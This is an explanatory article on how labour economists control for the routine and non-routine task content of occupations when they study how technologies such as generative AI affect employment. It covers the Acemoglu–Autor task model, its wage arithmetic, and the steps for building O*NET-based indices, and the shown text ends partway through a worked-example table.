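# Controlling for the Task Content of Occupations: Routine Work, the Acemoglu–Autor Indices and Studies of Technology Shocks to Employment

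## Tasks, skills and the five kinds of work

Labour economists control for the task content of occupations to separate a new technology's effect on employment from what was already happening to jobs of the same kind. They have done this in studies of computers, import competition, industrial robots and, more recently, generative AI. They usually use five indices that Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built for a chapter in the 2011 *Handbook of Labor Economics*. The indices score each occupation on routine cognitive, routine manual, non-routine analytical, non-routine interpersonal and non-routine manual work. Researchers include these scores in a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome such as employment varies with several factors at once.

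Such scores are needed whenever researchers find that employment has fallen in jobs exposed to a new technology. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026. They estimated that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment among less-exposed workers of the same age. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no evidence of job loss across the whole economy. AI may have caused the gap among young workers, but exposed occupations have other things in common besides AI exposure. If one of those was already reducing employment, a comparison of exposed with less-exposed workers will include its effect too.

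Data entry keyers, who type the contents of bills, cheques and forms into computer systems, show how large the problem can be. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 376,970 of them in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, 286,540 in the May 2007 edition, 211,200 in the May 2011 edition and 147,170 in its figures for May 2021. About three-fifths of the jobs had therefore gone a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yet the occupation also ranks near the top on current measures of exposure to AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, places it among the ten most exposed in the United States, with 67 percent of its work covered.

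Between 2011 and 2021 the number of data entry keyers fell by about 3.6 percent a year. Five more years at that pace would remove roughly a sixth of the jobs even without language models, and an economist who compared employment in 2021 and 2026 using a regression with only an AI exposure score would attribute that loss to AI. The old pace would not necessarily have continued, and a later round of the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey put the number slightly higher, at 154,230. A careful reader can look up the history of one occupation and argue about it, but for several hundred occupations the economist needs a measure of what the declining ones had in common. The leading candidate is the kind of work people do in them.

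### Tasks and skills

Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, named loose and inconsistent definitions of tasks as one of the main pitfalls in the research. He defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". A skill is a worker's capability for performing tasks. Skills produce output only when workers apply them to tasks, for which they earn a wage.

Autor points out that if workers with a given skill always did the same tasks, nobody would need to distinguish skills from tasks. The distinction is useful when tasks are reassigned. Airlines, for example, installed kiosks that assign seats and print boarding passes, which gate agents used to do at the counter. Computers also let the same agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets quickly. An agent who stayed through the change had much the same skills afterwards but rather different tasks.

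An occupation is a group of jobs that involve broadly the same tasks. Government statisticians give each one a title and a code (data entry keyers are 43-9021). An occupation's task content is how intensively its workers do each kind of task. This is an average over many workplaces, so an accurate score for an occupation may not describe a particular worker in it.

### What makes a task routine

Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced the idea of a routine task in a 2003 paper on computers and the demand for skills. A task is routine in their sense if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, whether it is mental or physical and whether or not people find it boring. Acemoglu and Autor use washing dishes as an example of a task that is mundane but not routine, because it is very hard to write instructions for noticing grease, judging how hard to scrub and picking up a chipped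 glass safely. Their example of a routine task is adding a column of numbers, which takes schooling and concentration but follows a completely known procedure that a calculator can carry out.

Tasks can become routine over time. Firms tend to give an unfamiliar task to people first, because workers can draw on outside knowledge and improvise when they meet an unexpected obstacle, and few machines can. Autor argues that automating the task takes greater mastery than performing it, because someone has to understand it well enough to spell it out for a relatively inflexible machine.

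Even when a machine can do a task, an employer may not use it. Autor gives the example of the car maker Nissan, which used industrial robots heavily in Japan but sparingly in India, where the same robots were available, because Indian wages were about a tenth of Japanese ones. A high score for routine work therefore means that machines could technically do much of the work, but it is a weaker guide to whether, when or where employers will use them.

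### The five kinds

The indices divide work into routine and non-routine, and into cognitive and manual. Acemoglu and Autor then split non-routine cognitive work in two, because solving hard problems and managing difficult people take different skills.

Routine cognitive work means handling information by a fixed procedure, as bookkeepers, bank tellers and data entry keyers do. Routine manual work means repeating the same physical operations, often at a speed set by a machine. Assembly-line workers and sewing machine operators do a lot of it. Both kinds were well suited to automation with late twentieth-century technology, cognitive work through office software and manual work through factory automation.

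Engineers, economists and software developers do mostly non-routine analytical work: they interpret information and solve problems for which no procedure exists yet. Non-routine interpersonal work involves leading, teaching or persuading other people, and it is a large part of the job for managers, schoolteachers and social workers. Truck drivers, electricians, roofers and cleaners do non-routine manual work, which requires movement and dexterity in surroundings that keep changing. Pay in these occupations varies widely, but many non-routine manual jobs pay little, while analytical and managerial jobs tend to pay well. Non-routine work is therefore found at both ends of the wage scale, with much of the routine work in between.

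Measuring how much of each kind of work an occupation contains requires a description of the occupation. The US Department of Labor sponsors the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, a database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates the occupation on hundreds of scales, largely from questionnaires that workers fill in. According to the *Overview* on its website, the database is free to the public and continuously updated. It replaced a printed reference book, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. The National Academies date the first edition to 1939, when a federal employment service created six years earlier was trying to find jobs for millions of unemployed Americans. Autor, Levy and Murnane used the Dictionary to measure task content in 2003, and Acemoglu and Autor later used O*NET.

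The ratings for data entry keyers in O*NET OnLine's *Data Entry Keyers* show a mix of routine and non-routine work. Being exact or accurate is extremely important in the job according to 88 percent of respondents, and 84 percent said the same of repeating the same tasks. But the job also scores 80 out of 100 for the importance of making decisions and solving problems, and 64 each for analysing data and for maintaining relationships with other people. The most important item on the task list is finding errors and correcting them or reporting them to a supervisor, which scores 96, compared with 88 for keying in the documents. Respondents were split on physical work, with 46 percent saying they use their hands to handle or control objects almost continually and 47 percent saying they never do.

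Every occupation mixes the five kinds of work, so the indices give each occupation five scores, one for the intensity of each kind, instead of assigning it to a single category. Data entry keyers, for example, can score high on routine cognitive work while still doing some of the other four kinds. Economists speak of "routine jobs", and some studies divide occupations into routine and non-routine groups for convenience, but this division ignores the difference between an occupation just over the line and one far beyond it.

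### From skill bias to routine bias

Before economists analyzed technology through tasks, the theory of skill-biased technological change held that new technology raises the productivity of educated workers more than that of other workers. This was a reasonable explanation for why American graduates' pay had risen relative to other workers' even as the number of graduates grew. The standard model behind it gives high-skilled and low-skilled workers fixed roles in production. Autor calls this the canonical model and objects that it only allows a machine to help a type of worker or compete with that type. In the model, a machine cannot take over some of a worker's tasks while assisting with the rest, as the airport kiosks did.

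Some of the model's predictions were also wrong. In the model, any technical improvement that makes one group more productive raises the real wages of both groups, which does not easily explain periods when some workers' pay fell. And if technology favours skill, demand should rise steadily from the bottom of the occupational ladder to the top.

In their 2011 chapter, Acemoglu and Autor grouped American workers into broad occupations and followed each group's share of employment. Four middle groups (sales, office and administrative support, production and craft work, and machine operators and labourers) together held 57.3 percent of US employment in 1979, 48.6 percent in 2007 and 45.7 percent in 2009. A quarter of the fall came in the last two years, during a deep recession. The lost share went to managers, professionals and technicians above the middle and to service occupations below it,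 such as food preparation, cleaning and personal care. Economists call this pattern job polarization.

Routine-biased technological change fits the pattern better. Clerks and factory operatives are in the middle groups, and a large part of their work followed rules, so cheap computers took over much of it. Computers also made analysts and managers more productive, but had little effect on the work of cleaners and care workers. Education still matters, though mostly through the tasks it qualifies people for. Acemoglu and Autor gave the argument a formal model, in which workers and machines compete for tasks and each task goes to whichever can do it most cheaply. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) extends the analysis to an economy with many sectors and treats automation and the creation of new tasks as distinct kinds of technical change.

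The polarization figures alone do not establish that computers were responsible. As Autor notes, work that can be written down as rules is also easy to send abroad once communication is cheap, so offshoring may explain part of the decline in routine jobs. This ambiguity matters less for studies of later technologies such as generative AI, which need to account for the decline in routine work whatever its cause.

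### Exposure measures and controls

An exposure measure is a score for how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or affect. Researchers usually build one by rating each of the occupation's tasks and averaging the ratings.

Anthropic's measure starts from ratings that other researchers published in 2023, which give a task 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic then counts only the feasible tasks for which it sees enough work-related use of Claude. It gives full weight to use that automates the task and half weight to use that assists a person, then averages across the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered 33 percent. Data entry is both exposed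 to AI and routine, but computer programmers, the most exposed occupation at 75 percent, do mostly analytical work that is far from routine in the 2003 sense.

A control is a variable that a researcher adds to a regression so that its effect is not mistaken for that of the variable of interest. Controlling for task content in effect compares occupations that differ in exposure to a technology but involve similar amounts of each kind of work.

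Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) show how much a control can change a result in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, although their control was the interest rate. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. Workers in AI-exposed occupations normally face a much lower risk than others, but that advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. When they dated the arrival of AI to November 2022 and left out interest rates, exposure appeared to have a large and highly significant effect after the launch. They then let the effect of exposure vary with the federal funds rate, the main US policy rate, which the Federal Reserve had started raising eight months before the launch. With that change, the exposure effect after the launch was no longer significant and explained almost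 none of the remaining variation.

That result depends partly on timing. Interest rates stayed high for much of the period in which firms were adopting AI, and a control that moves with the technology can absorb some of its real effect. The early-2022 turn is stronger evidence, because a product that nobody could yet use is unlikely to have caused it. Controlling for task content raises the same problem across occupations instead of over time. If AI does replace people in clerical work, holding routine cognitive content constant will remove some of the true effect along with the older decline in that work. Separating the two requires occupations such as programming, where exposure is high and routine content is low.

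## Why automating some tasks changes the demand for labour

When machines take over routine work, the workers who did it look for other work, which changes pay and employment in jobs that have not been automated. Economists therefore need a model of how workers and machines divide tasks before they can decide what a regression should hold constant. Acemoglu and Autor (2011) built one in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, the handbook chapter that also contains the five indices. They combined earlier work on tasks with a 1977 model of international trade, in which each country makes the goods it can produce relatively cheaply. In their model, groups of workers replace countries and tasks replace goods.

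### Tasks, workers and machines

The model economy produces a single final good, which stands for everything people buy. Firms make it by combining a continuum of tasks, one for every number between 0 and 1. The number, i, rises with the task's complexity, so clearing tables might be near 0 and designing a bridge near 1. A group of workers that does every task from 0.2 to 0.5 does 30 percent of all tasks.

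Firms need some of every task. With Y for total output and y(i) for the amount of task i, they combine tasks according to

ln Y = ∫ ln y(i) di, with i running from 0 to 1.

This is a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If a task becomes cheaper, firms use just enough more of it to keep their spending on it unchanged relative to other tasks. Firms therefore spend the same amount on every task, and whoever does 30 percent of the tasks receives 30 percent of all spending. The final good has a price of 1, so wages in the model are real wages.

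The workforce has three skill groups, with L low-skilled, M middle-skilled and H high-skilled workers. Any group can do any task, and so can machines if they are good enough at it:

y(i) = A_L α_L(i) l(i) + A_M α_M(i) m(i) + A_H α_H(i) h(i) + A_K α_K(i) k(i).

Here l(i) is the number of low-skilled workers that firms assign to task i, and α_L(i) is how productive those workers are in that task. A_L scales their productivity equally in all tasks. The other terms are defined the same way for middle-skilled workers, high-skilled workers and machines. Firms can rent machines at a constant price. Because the terms are added together, workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, and firms give each task to whichever does it most cheaply.

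The equation separates two kinds of technical change that the older canonical model treated as one. A technology that makes graduates better at everything raises A_H. Automation raises α_K(i), the productivity of machines, for particular tasks that people used to do.

Acemoglu and Autor also assume that the ratios α_L(i)/α_M(i) and α_M(i)/α_H(i) both fall as i rises, so that more skilled workers have a comparative advantage in more complex tasks. A surgeon may clear tables faster than a waiter, but the waiter is the cheaper choice because the surgeon's time is worth far more in the operating theatre.

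### Where each group's tasks begin and end

Without machines, this assumption divides the tasks into three adjacent blocks. Low-skilled workers do the tasks from 0 to a threshold I_L, middle-skilled workers do those between I_L and a second threshold I_H, and high-skilled workers do the rest.

Within a block, every worker earns the same wage, because anyone in a badly paid task could move to a better paid one. Task prices adjust to make this so: where workers are more productive, the price of the task is proportionately lower. Equal spending then implies that firms put equal numbers of workers on each task in the block, L/I_L of them in the case of low-skilled work. In competitive markets with no machines, all the money spent on a block goes to the workers who do it, so the three wages are

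w_L = I_L × Y / L

w_M = (I_H − I_L) × Y / M

w_H = (1 − I_H) × Y / H.

Dividing one by another removes Y and leaves the relative wages:

w_M / w_L = [(I_H − I_L) / I_L] × (L / M)

w_H / w_M = [(1 − I_H) / (I_H − I_L)] × (M / H).

The relative pay of a group of workers rises if the group's range of tasks widens, and falls if more workers join the group while the range stays the same.

What fixes the thresholds is a no-arbitrage condition, meaning that firms cannot save money by moving a task from one group to another. At I_L, a unit of the task must cost the same whether low-skilled or middle-skilled workers produce it. If low-skilled workers were cheaper there, firms would give them slightly more complex tasks too, and the threshold would move up until the saving disappeared. The cost of a unit is the wage divided by productivity, so the condition at I_L is w_L / [A_L α_L(I_L)] = w_M / [A_M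 α_M(I_L)]. Substituting the wages from above gives

A_L α_L(I_L) × L / I_L = A_M α_M(I_L) × M / (I_H − I_L),

and the same reasoning at the upper threshold gives

A_M α_M(I_H) × M / (I_H − I_L) = A_H α_H(I_H) × H / (1 − I_H).

Acemoglu and Autor show that these two equations in two unknowns have exactly one solution. The thresholds determine relative wages, and the price of the final good then determines the level of each wage.

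### Machines in the middle

Suppose that a low-skilled worker produces 1 unit a day of any task, a middle-skilled worker 3i units and a high-skilled worker 4.5i² units. At task 0.2 the middle-skilled worker manages only 0.6 units and the high-skilled worker 0.18. At task 0.9 they produce 2.7 and about 3.6. Suppose too that the groups are the same size and the three general productivity factors equal 1. The no-arbitrage conditions then reduce to

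I_H − I_L = 3 × I_L²

1 − I_H = 1.5 × I_H × (I_H − I_L).

Thresholds of one-third and two-thirds satisfy both. Each of the three groups does a third of the tasks and earns the same wage. This is unrealistic but makes the later changes easy to follow.

Suppose machines now become cheap enough to take over the tasks from 0.45 to 0.55, which three in ten middle-skilled workers were doing. The middle-skilled group's range is now I_H − I_L − 0.1. Substituting this for I_H − I_L in both equations gives new thresholds of about 0.310 for I_L and 0.698 for I_H. Low-skilled workers now do 31.0 percent of all tasks, middle-skilled workers 28.8 percent, high-skilled workers 30.2 percent and machines 10 percent. The ratio of middle-skilled to low-skilled wages falls from 1 to 0.288/0.310, or about 0.93, and the ratio of high-skilled to middle-skilled wages rises to about 1.05.

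The thresholds move because the displaced workers crowd into the middle tasks that people still do. With more workers on each of those tasks, middle-skilled labour becomes cheaper. Firms then hire middle-skilled workers for tasks just below one-third, which low-skilled workers used to do, and for tasks just above two-thirds, which high-skilled workers used to do. At the new thresholds, about 81 percent of middle-skilled workers do the remaining tasks from their group's original range, up from 70 percent at the start. Another 8 percent have moved down into simpler work and 11 percent up into more complex work.

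This is the formal version of job polarization, and it happens although the machines took no task from either end.

In the model, automation always makes middle-skilled workers lose ground to both other groups, but it can either widen or narrow the gap between the top and the bottom. In the example the gap narrows a little, with high-skilled pay falling to 0.97 of low-skilled pay. The direction depends on how fast comparative advantage changes at each threshold, multiplied by the size of the neighbouring group's range of tasks. In the example that product is 1 at the lower threshold and 0.5 at the upper one, so displaced workers can move up into high-skilled tasks more easily than down, and high-skilled workers face more of the competition.

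Acemoglu and Autor think it more plausible that workers displaced from middle-skill jobs compete mostly with less-skilled workers, because many Americans with a high-school diploma or some college education moved from clerical and production jobs into service jobs after 1980. If so, automating middle-skill jobs also widens the wage gap between high- and low-skilled workers.

Firms could also send the tasks between 0.45 and 0.55 abroad. The chapter models this case with the same equations and gets the same changes in relative wages, so researchers cannot tell from relative wages how much of the decline in routine work was due to offshoring.

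### Why real wages can still rise

Those ratios compare one group with another, so they don't show whether middle-skilled workers can buy more or less than before. Autor describes three influences on that. Having more workers on each remaining task lowers what an additional worker contributes, and some middle-skilled workers move into tasks in which they are less productive. But the automated tasks also become cheaper, so firms use much more of them, which makes the tasks that people still do more valuable. Autor's example is routine calculation, which has grown enormously since it stopped being a human job, as the amount of computing in a single Google query shows.

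In the example, middle-skilled workers' share of output per unit of labour they supply falls from 33.3 percent to 28.8 percent, so output has to grow by nearly 16 percent before their real wage recovers. Whether output grows that much depends on the cost of the machines. The table compares two cases, with that cost given relative to the cost of having middle-skilled workers do the same tasks at their original wage.

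| | Machines 10 percent cheaper | Machines 50 percent cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | +12.2% | +19.7% |
| Low-skilled real wage | +4.3% | +11.3% |
| Middle-skilled real wage | −3.0% | +3.5% |
| High-skilled real wage | +1.6% | +8.4% |
| Ratio of middle- to low-skilled wage | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The middle-skilled workers break even when machines are about 32 percent cheaper than human labour. When the saving is smaller, firms still automate, but the saving does not make up for the lost tasks. Automation is therefore worse for the workers it displaces when it is only slightly cheaper than human labour than when it is much cheaper.

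The ratio in the bottom row is the same whether middle-skilled workers ended up poorer or richer, which is a problem for anyone estimating the effect of a technology by comparing groups of workers. Acemoglu and colleagues note this about their own regressions, which relate each group's wage change to the tasks it lost. Any gain that reaches everyone goes into the regression's constant, so the estimates show how much a group fell behind others but not whether its real wage fell.

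### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In the 2011 model, tasks cover a fixed range from 0 to 1, so automation can only shrink the part done by people. Without new tasks, two centuries of mechanisation should have left people very little to do. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) allow the economy to create new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage over machines, such as programming and the technical work that came with computer-assisted design.

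Their framework gives a simple way to account for changes in labour demand, meaning the total that employers pay in wages. That total equals output multiplied by labour's share of output. When the elasticity between tasks is 1, labour's share is the share of tasks that people do, so that approximately

growth in labour demand = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect.

The productivity effect is the growth in output from doing tasks more cheaply. The displacement effect is the fall in labour's share when machines take over tasks, and the reinstatement effect is the rise in that share when new tasks go to people.

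In the example with machines 10 percent cheaper, output grows by 12.2 percent while labour's share falls from 100 to 90 percent. The two effects nearly cancel, so total wages rise by only 1 percent. If new tasks then raised labour's share to 95 percent with output unchanged, total wages would be 6.6 percent above where they started. In this framework, automation always lowers labour's share and new tasks always raise it, so how workers fare in the long run depends on which happens faster.

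Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the accounting to the United States and attributed the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred the task changes from industry-level data and did not observe individual tasks, so the attribution depends on the framework being right. Their term "task content of production" means the division of an industry's tasks between people and machines, whereas the five indices measure the task content of occupations.

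Real economies have many industries and more than three kinds of worker, so Acemoglu and colleagues extend the accounting to cover both. They add a term for shifts in spending between industries, since a boom in a labour-intensive industry raises the demand for labour even without automation. They also add ripple effects, which occur when workers displaced by machines compete for the marginal tasks of other groups, whose members then compete with the groups next to them. The slight narrowing of the low-skilled and high-skilled ranges in the example is a ripple effect with only three groups. With hundreds of groups, a propagation matrix records how strongly a shock to each group affects every other group.

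They also estimated the direct effects for 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the US. Between 1980 and 2016, if a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12 percent and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2 percent. If a group gained 10 percent more tasks through new work, its relative wage rose by 8.5 percent and it worked 26 percent more hours.

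Technologies that help workers with their existing tasks fit neither category. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which makes a worker faster only at drilling. They find that such improvements have fairly small effects on wages and can even lower them. If customers do not want many more holes, firms need fewer hours of drilling, and drillers' pay can fall although no machine has replaced them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting" and presuming that it raises their wages. By contrast, improving the machines used in tasks that are already automated, such as by upgrading inventory software, always raises real wages in their model.

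### The assumptions behind these results

The derivation assumes competitive markets. Workers move at once to the best task open to them and wages adjust until everyone has a job, so total employment in the example is the same before and after automation. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach in their review *AI and jobs*. They argue that most models compare the economy before a shock with the economy after it has settled, whereas displaced workers go through unemployment, may lack the skills for the available jobs and face wages that adjust slowly. Where wages do not fall, automation could cause job losses instead of the lower relative pay in the model. Studies of employment over two or three years mostly cover this period of adjustment, which the 2011 model does little to describe.

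Assuming a unit elasticity of substitution between tasks simplifies the model, but it also affects the predicted change in labour demand. If the elasticity were below 1, firms would spend a smaller share on tasks that machines had made cheaper, leaving a larger share for the tasks that people do. If it were above 1, spending would shift towards the automated tasks and labour would lose more.

The model needs at least three skill groups to produce polarization, but dividing workers sharply into groups is artificial. In an extension of the model, every worker has some amount of all three skills and chooses which one to use. A skilled production worker whose plant closes may take a food service job that uses a different, less valuable skill. Autor cites research showing that people who change jobs tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and tend to lose pay when the new tasks are less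 similar.

The model also has no occupations. In it, firms assign each task separately, whereas an employer usually hires a person to do a bundle of tasks. Autor suspects that many bundles are hard to break up without a loss of quality. His example is technical support in which a computer does the routine part and an agent who knows nothing beyond what is on the screen politely reads out the answer, which gives the customer poor service. Where routine and non-routine tasks complement each other, as he thinks they do for radiology technicians and electricians, automating one task may not eliminate the job. An accurate score for routine content can therefore overstate how many jobs are at risk.

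### Measuring tasks before or after the change

In the model, automation displaces the workers who were doing the automated tasks. How much they lose depends on their initial specialization and how good they are at other tasks. Acemoglu and Autor apply this idea to data by grouping American workers by sex, education, age and region. They use the kinds of occupations each group held in 1959 as a rough guide to its comparative advantage, then follow the groups' wages over the next five decades.

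Acemoglu and Autor warn against regressing people's wages on the tasks they do now, in the way labour economists have long regressed wages on years of schooling, and Autor repeats the warning. Most people finish school before they start work, so schooling can reasonably count as given. But the tasks a person does today depend partly on today's wages, because workers and firms consider those wages when they choose tasks.

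In the earlier example, without machines, low-, middle- and high-skilled workers each do a third of the tasks. If a new technology makes high-skilled workers 50 percent more productive in every task, the upper threshold falls from 0.667 to about 0.604, so they take over tasks such as number 0.65 from middle-skilled workers. Relative to low-skilled pay, the wage of whoever does task 0.65 rises by 27 percent, while the wage of middle-skilled workers falls by 6 percent. A regression of wages on current tasks would be misleading here, because it would show rising rewards for work that middle-skilled workers had just lost.

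Something similar seems to have happened in American offices and factories. As employment in clerical and production occupations declined, the share of college-educated workers in them rose. Autor attributes this to educated workers' advantage in the non-routine tasks that remain. Average pay in a routine occupation could then hold up while the people who used to work in it earned less elsewhere.

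Following groups of workers instead of tasks avoids this problem, but to know how much displaced workers will lose, an economist would still have to know how productive they would be in tasks they have never done. No such data exist for workers. Autor contrasts this with a study of American farming by Arnaud Costinot and Dave Donaldson, who had agronomic estimates of how much of every crop each parcel of land could yield, including crops nobody had planted there.

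The example with machines shows another difficulty for studies of occupational employment. The automated tasks lose all their workers, and the remaining 90 percent of tasks gain 11 percent on average because the model gives every displaced worker a new task. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a large gap in employment growth, although total employment had not changed. The model exaggerates the gain in the comparison group, since not every displaced worker finds a new job in practice. But if some of them do, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations includes that gain and overstates the number of jobs lost overall.

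The warning about current tasks also applies when task content is a control. Suppose AI takes over most of the typing in data entry, and the remaining keyers spend their days resolving errors and dealing with clients. Ratings collected after that change would make the occupation look less routine than it was when the technology arrived. The control would then contain some of the effect that the regression is meant to measure, so it is safer to use scores from before the technology spread.

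## Building the five indices and attaching them to jobs

To control for task content, a researcher needs a score for every job in the data. Acemoglu and Autor explain how they built their scores in the data appendix to their 2011 chapter, and anyone can repeat the work with free files from O*NET and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The arithmetic is easy, and most errors come from joining files that use different occupation codes, years or units. These errors are easy to miss because a regression on the wrong scores still produces plausible results.

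### The sixteen scales

O*NET's Work Activities file rates what people do in an occupation, such as analysing data or coaching others. Its Work Context file rates the conditions of the job, such as how much time workers spend making repetitive motions. Acemoglu and Autor chose 16 scales, four for non-routine manual work and three for each of the other four indices. They list the scales without justifying each one, so the reasons in the table come from the definitions of the five kinds of work.

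| Index | O*NET scale | Code | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | Analyzing data or information | 4.A.2.a.4 | Finding causes and patterns has no fixed procedure |
| Non-routine analytical | Thinking creatively | 4.A.2.b.2 | Nobody has written rules for a new design |
| Non-routine analytical | Interpreting information for others | 4.A.4.a.1 | A good explanation depends on the listener |
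| Non-routine interpersonal | Establishing and maintaining personal relationships | 4.A.4.a.4 | Trust depends on responding to particular people |
| Non-routine interpersonal | Guiding, directing and motivating subordinates | 4.A.4.b.4 | Managers deal with people who react differently |
| Non-routine interpersonal | Coaching and developing others | 4.A.4.b.5 | Teachers adapt to what each learner gets wrong |
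| Routine cognitive | Importance of repeating the same tasks | 4.C.3.b.7 | Repetition makes it worthwhile to write rules |
| Routine cognitive | Importance of being exact or accurate | 4.C.3.b.4 | Rules suit tasks that have a correct answer |
| Routine cognitive | Structured versus unstructured work (reversed) | 4.C.3.b.8 | Workers with little say over their tasks follow a set procedure |
| Routine manual | Pace determined by speed of equipment | 4.C.3.d.3 | A machine already sets the order and timing |
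| Routine manual | Controlling machines and processes | 4.A.3.a.3 | Typical of factory processes with known settings |
| Routine manual | Time spent making repetitive motions | 4.C.2.d.1.i | The same movement can be mechanized once and reused |
| Non-routine manual | Operating vehicles, mechanized devices or equipment | 4.A.3.a.4 | Roads and sites keep changing |
| Non-routine manual | Time spent using hands to handle, control or feel objects | 4.C.2.d.1.g | Handling varied objects takes touch and adjustment |
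| Non-routine manual | Manual dexterity | 1.A.2.a.2 | Quick, coordinated hand movements are hard to program |
| Non-routine manual | Spatial orientation | 1.A.1.f.1 | Workers must keep track of where they are |

Codes that begin with 4.A are in the Work Activities file, those that begin with 4.C are in Work Context, and the two that begin with 1.A are in Abilities. The appendix describes all the indices as composites of activity and context scales, so a researcher who downloads only those two files will build the non-routine manual index from two scales instead of four. The ability scales also blur the distinction between tasks and skills, because they rate what a worker must be able to do, whereas the other 14 scales rate the job itself. Dexterity is useful to assembly-line workers as well as roofers, which may be one reason production workers score high on both manual indices.

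The name of the reversed scale, "structured versus unstructured work", can mislead. A high rating means that workers have a lot of freedom to set their own tasks, priorities and goals. The index should rise as that freedom falls, so the rating has to enter with a minus sign.

O*NET rates each activity and ability on its importance, from 1 to 5, and on the level of it the job requires, from 0 to 7. Acemoglu and Autor use the importance ratings. Level ratings are harder to compare over time because the questionnaire illustrates points on the scale with example tasks, and some of those examples have changed. Reviewers rewrote 60 of the 222 examples they reviewed for the Knowledge and Work Activities questionnaires, according to *O*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates*, a report by the research contractor HumRRO. In release 30.2, in February 2026, O*NET changed the published markers on both questionnaires'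 level scales to low, moderate and high.

O*NET's *Work Context* has a single rating for each scale, usually from 1 to 5, but the data column in its file holds both the mean rating and the percentage of respondents who chose each answer, such as the 88 percent of data entry keyers who call exactness extremely important. The indices require the mean, which the file labels CX. Averaging the whole column produces "ratings" far above 5.

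Some researchers convert ratings to a range of 0 to 100 by subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) do this in *Who Counts as Exposed?* when they give language models a description of each workplace. Because the conversion is linear, it doesn't change the standardized scores.

### The offshorability index

Acemoglu and Autor also built a sixth index for how easily an employer could move a job abroad, the other possible cause of the decline in routine work. The index uses seven scales, all reversed, which rate work that ties a job to a place or to the people in it:

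- face-to-face discussions (4.C.1.a.2.l)
- assisting and caring for others (4.A.4.a.5)
- performing for or working directly with the public (4.A.4.a.8)
- inspecting equipment, structures or material (4.A.1.b.2)
- handling and moving objects (4.A.3.a.2)
- repairing and maintaining mechanical equipment, at half weight (4.A.3.b.4)
- repairing and maintaining electronic equipment, at half weight (4.A.3.b.5)

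The half weights make the two kinds of repair together count as one item. None of the seven scales appears in the five indices, so a researcher can include offshorability alongside them without using the same rating twice. But clerical and sales jobs score highest among the broad occupational groups on both routine cognitive work and offshorability, so the two can be hard to separate in a regression.

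### From ratings to scores

The procedure has six steps.

1. Combine the detailed O*NET occupations into the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the government's six-digit list. O*NET adds two digits of its own to these codes, so data entry keyers are 43-9021.00.
2. Standardize each scale across occupations, using employment as the weight, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
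3. Add up the standardized scales in each index, with a minus sign for the reversed one.
4. Standardize each sum in the same way.
5. Average the scores into the occupation codes that the Census Bureau uses in its household surveys, weighting by employment.
6. Average again into 326 occupations whose definitions stay the same from one census to the next.

In symbols, let x(s,o) be the rating of occupation o on scale s, and w(o) the occupation's share of total employment. The weighted mean of the scale is μ(s) = Σ w(o) x(s,o), its variance is σ²(s) = Σ w(o) [x(s,o) − μ(s)]², and the standardized rating is

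z(s,o) = [x(s,o) − μ(s)] / σ(s).

An index is the sum of its z values divided by the weighted standard deviation of that sum. Because the scales enter as z values, each counts equally in the index, although one may have far more spread than another in the raw ratings. The second standardization is needed because the spread of a sum depends on how closely its parts move together, so without it a score of 2 would mean something different on each index.

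The appendix doesn't specify how to carry out step 1 when O*NET rates several specialities within one SOC occupation. Industrial production managers, for example, share their code with five specialities, including geothermal and hydroelectric production managers. A simple average gives those small specialities five-sixths of the weight. Official employment counts generally stop at six digits, so the ratings usually can't be weighted by employment. A sensible alternative is to keep the parent occupation's rating wherever O*NET has one.

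The employment weights have a larger effect in steps 5 and 6. If a Census code combines an occupation of 90,000 people that scores 1 with one of 10,000 that scores −1, the weighted average is 0.8 and the unweighted average is 0. Acemoglu and Autor took their weights through step 5 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey, pooled over 2005 to 2007. In step 6 they used the 2000 Census.

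Averaging also narrows the spread, so the final scores no longer have a standard deviation of exactly 1. A researcher can rescale them again in the regression sample to read a coefficient as the effect of one standard deviation. Rescaling an index changes its coefficient but not the estimated effect of AI exposure.

David Dorn, an economist at the University of Zurich, publishes the files needed for step 6 under the name occ1990dd. They translate the occupation codes of each census from 1950 to 2010 into one consistent list, which is fully covered from 1980 onward. Only studies that span several revisions of the codes need this step. A study of generative AI that begins in 2021 can keep more detail by attaching the scores at the SOC or Census level.

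### A worked example

The table applies steps 2 to 4 to an invented economy with four occupations. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from O*NET.

| | Clerks | Machine operators | Cleaners | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of employment | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Repeating the same tasks | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Being exact or accurate | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
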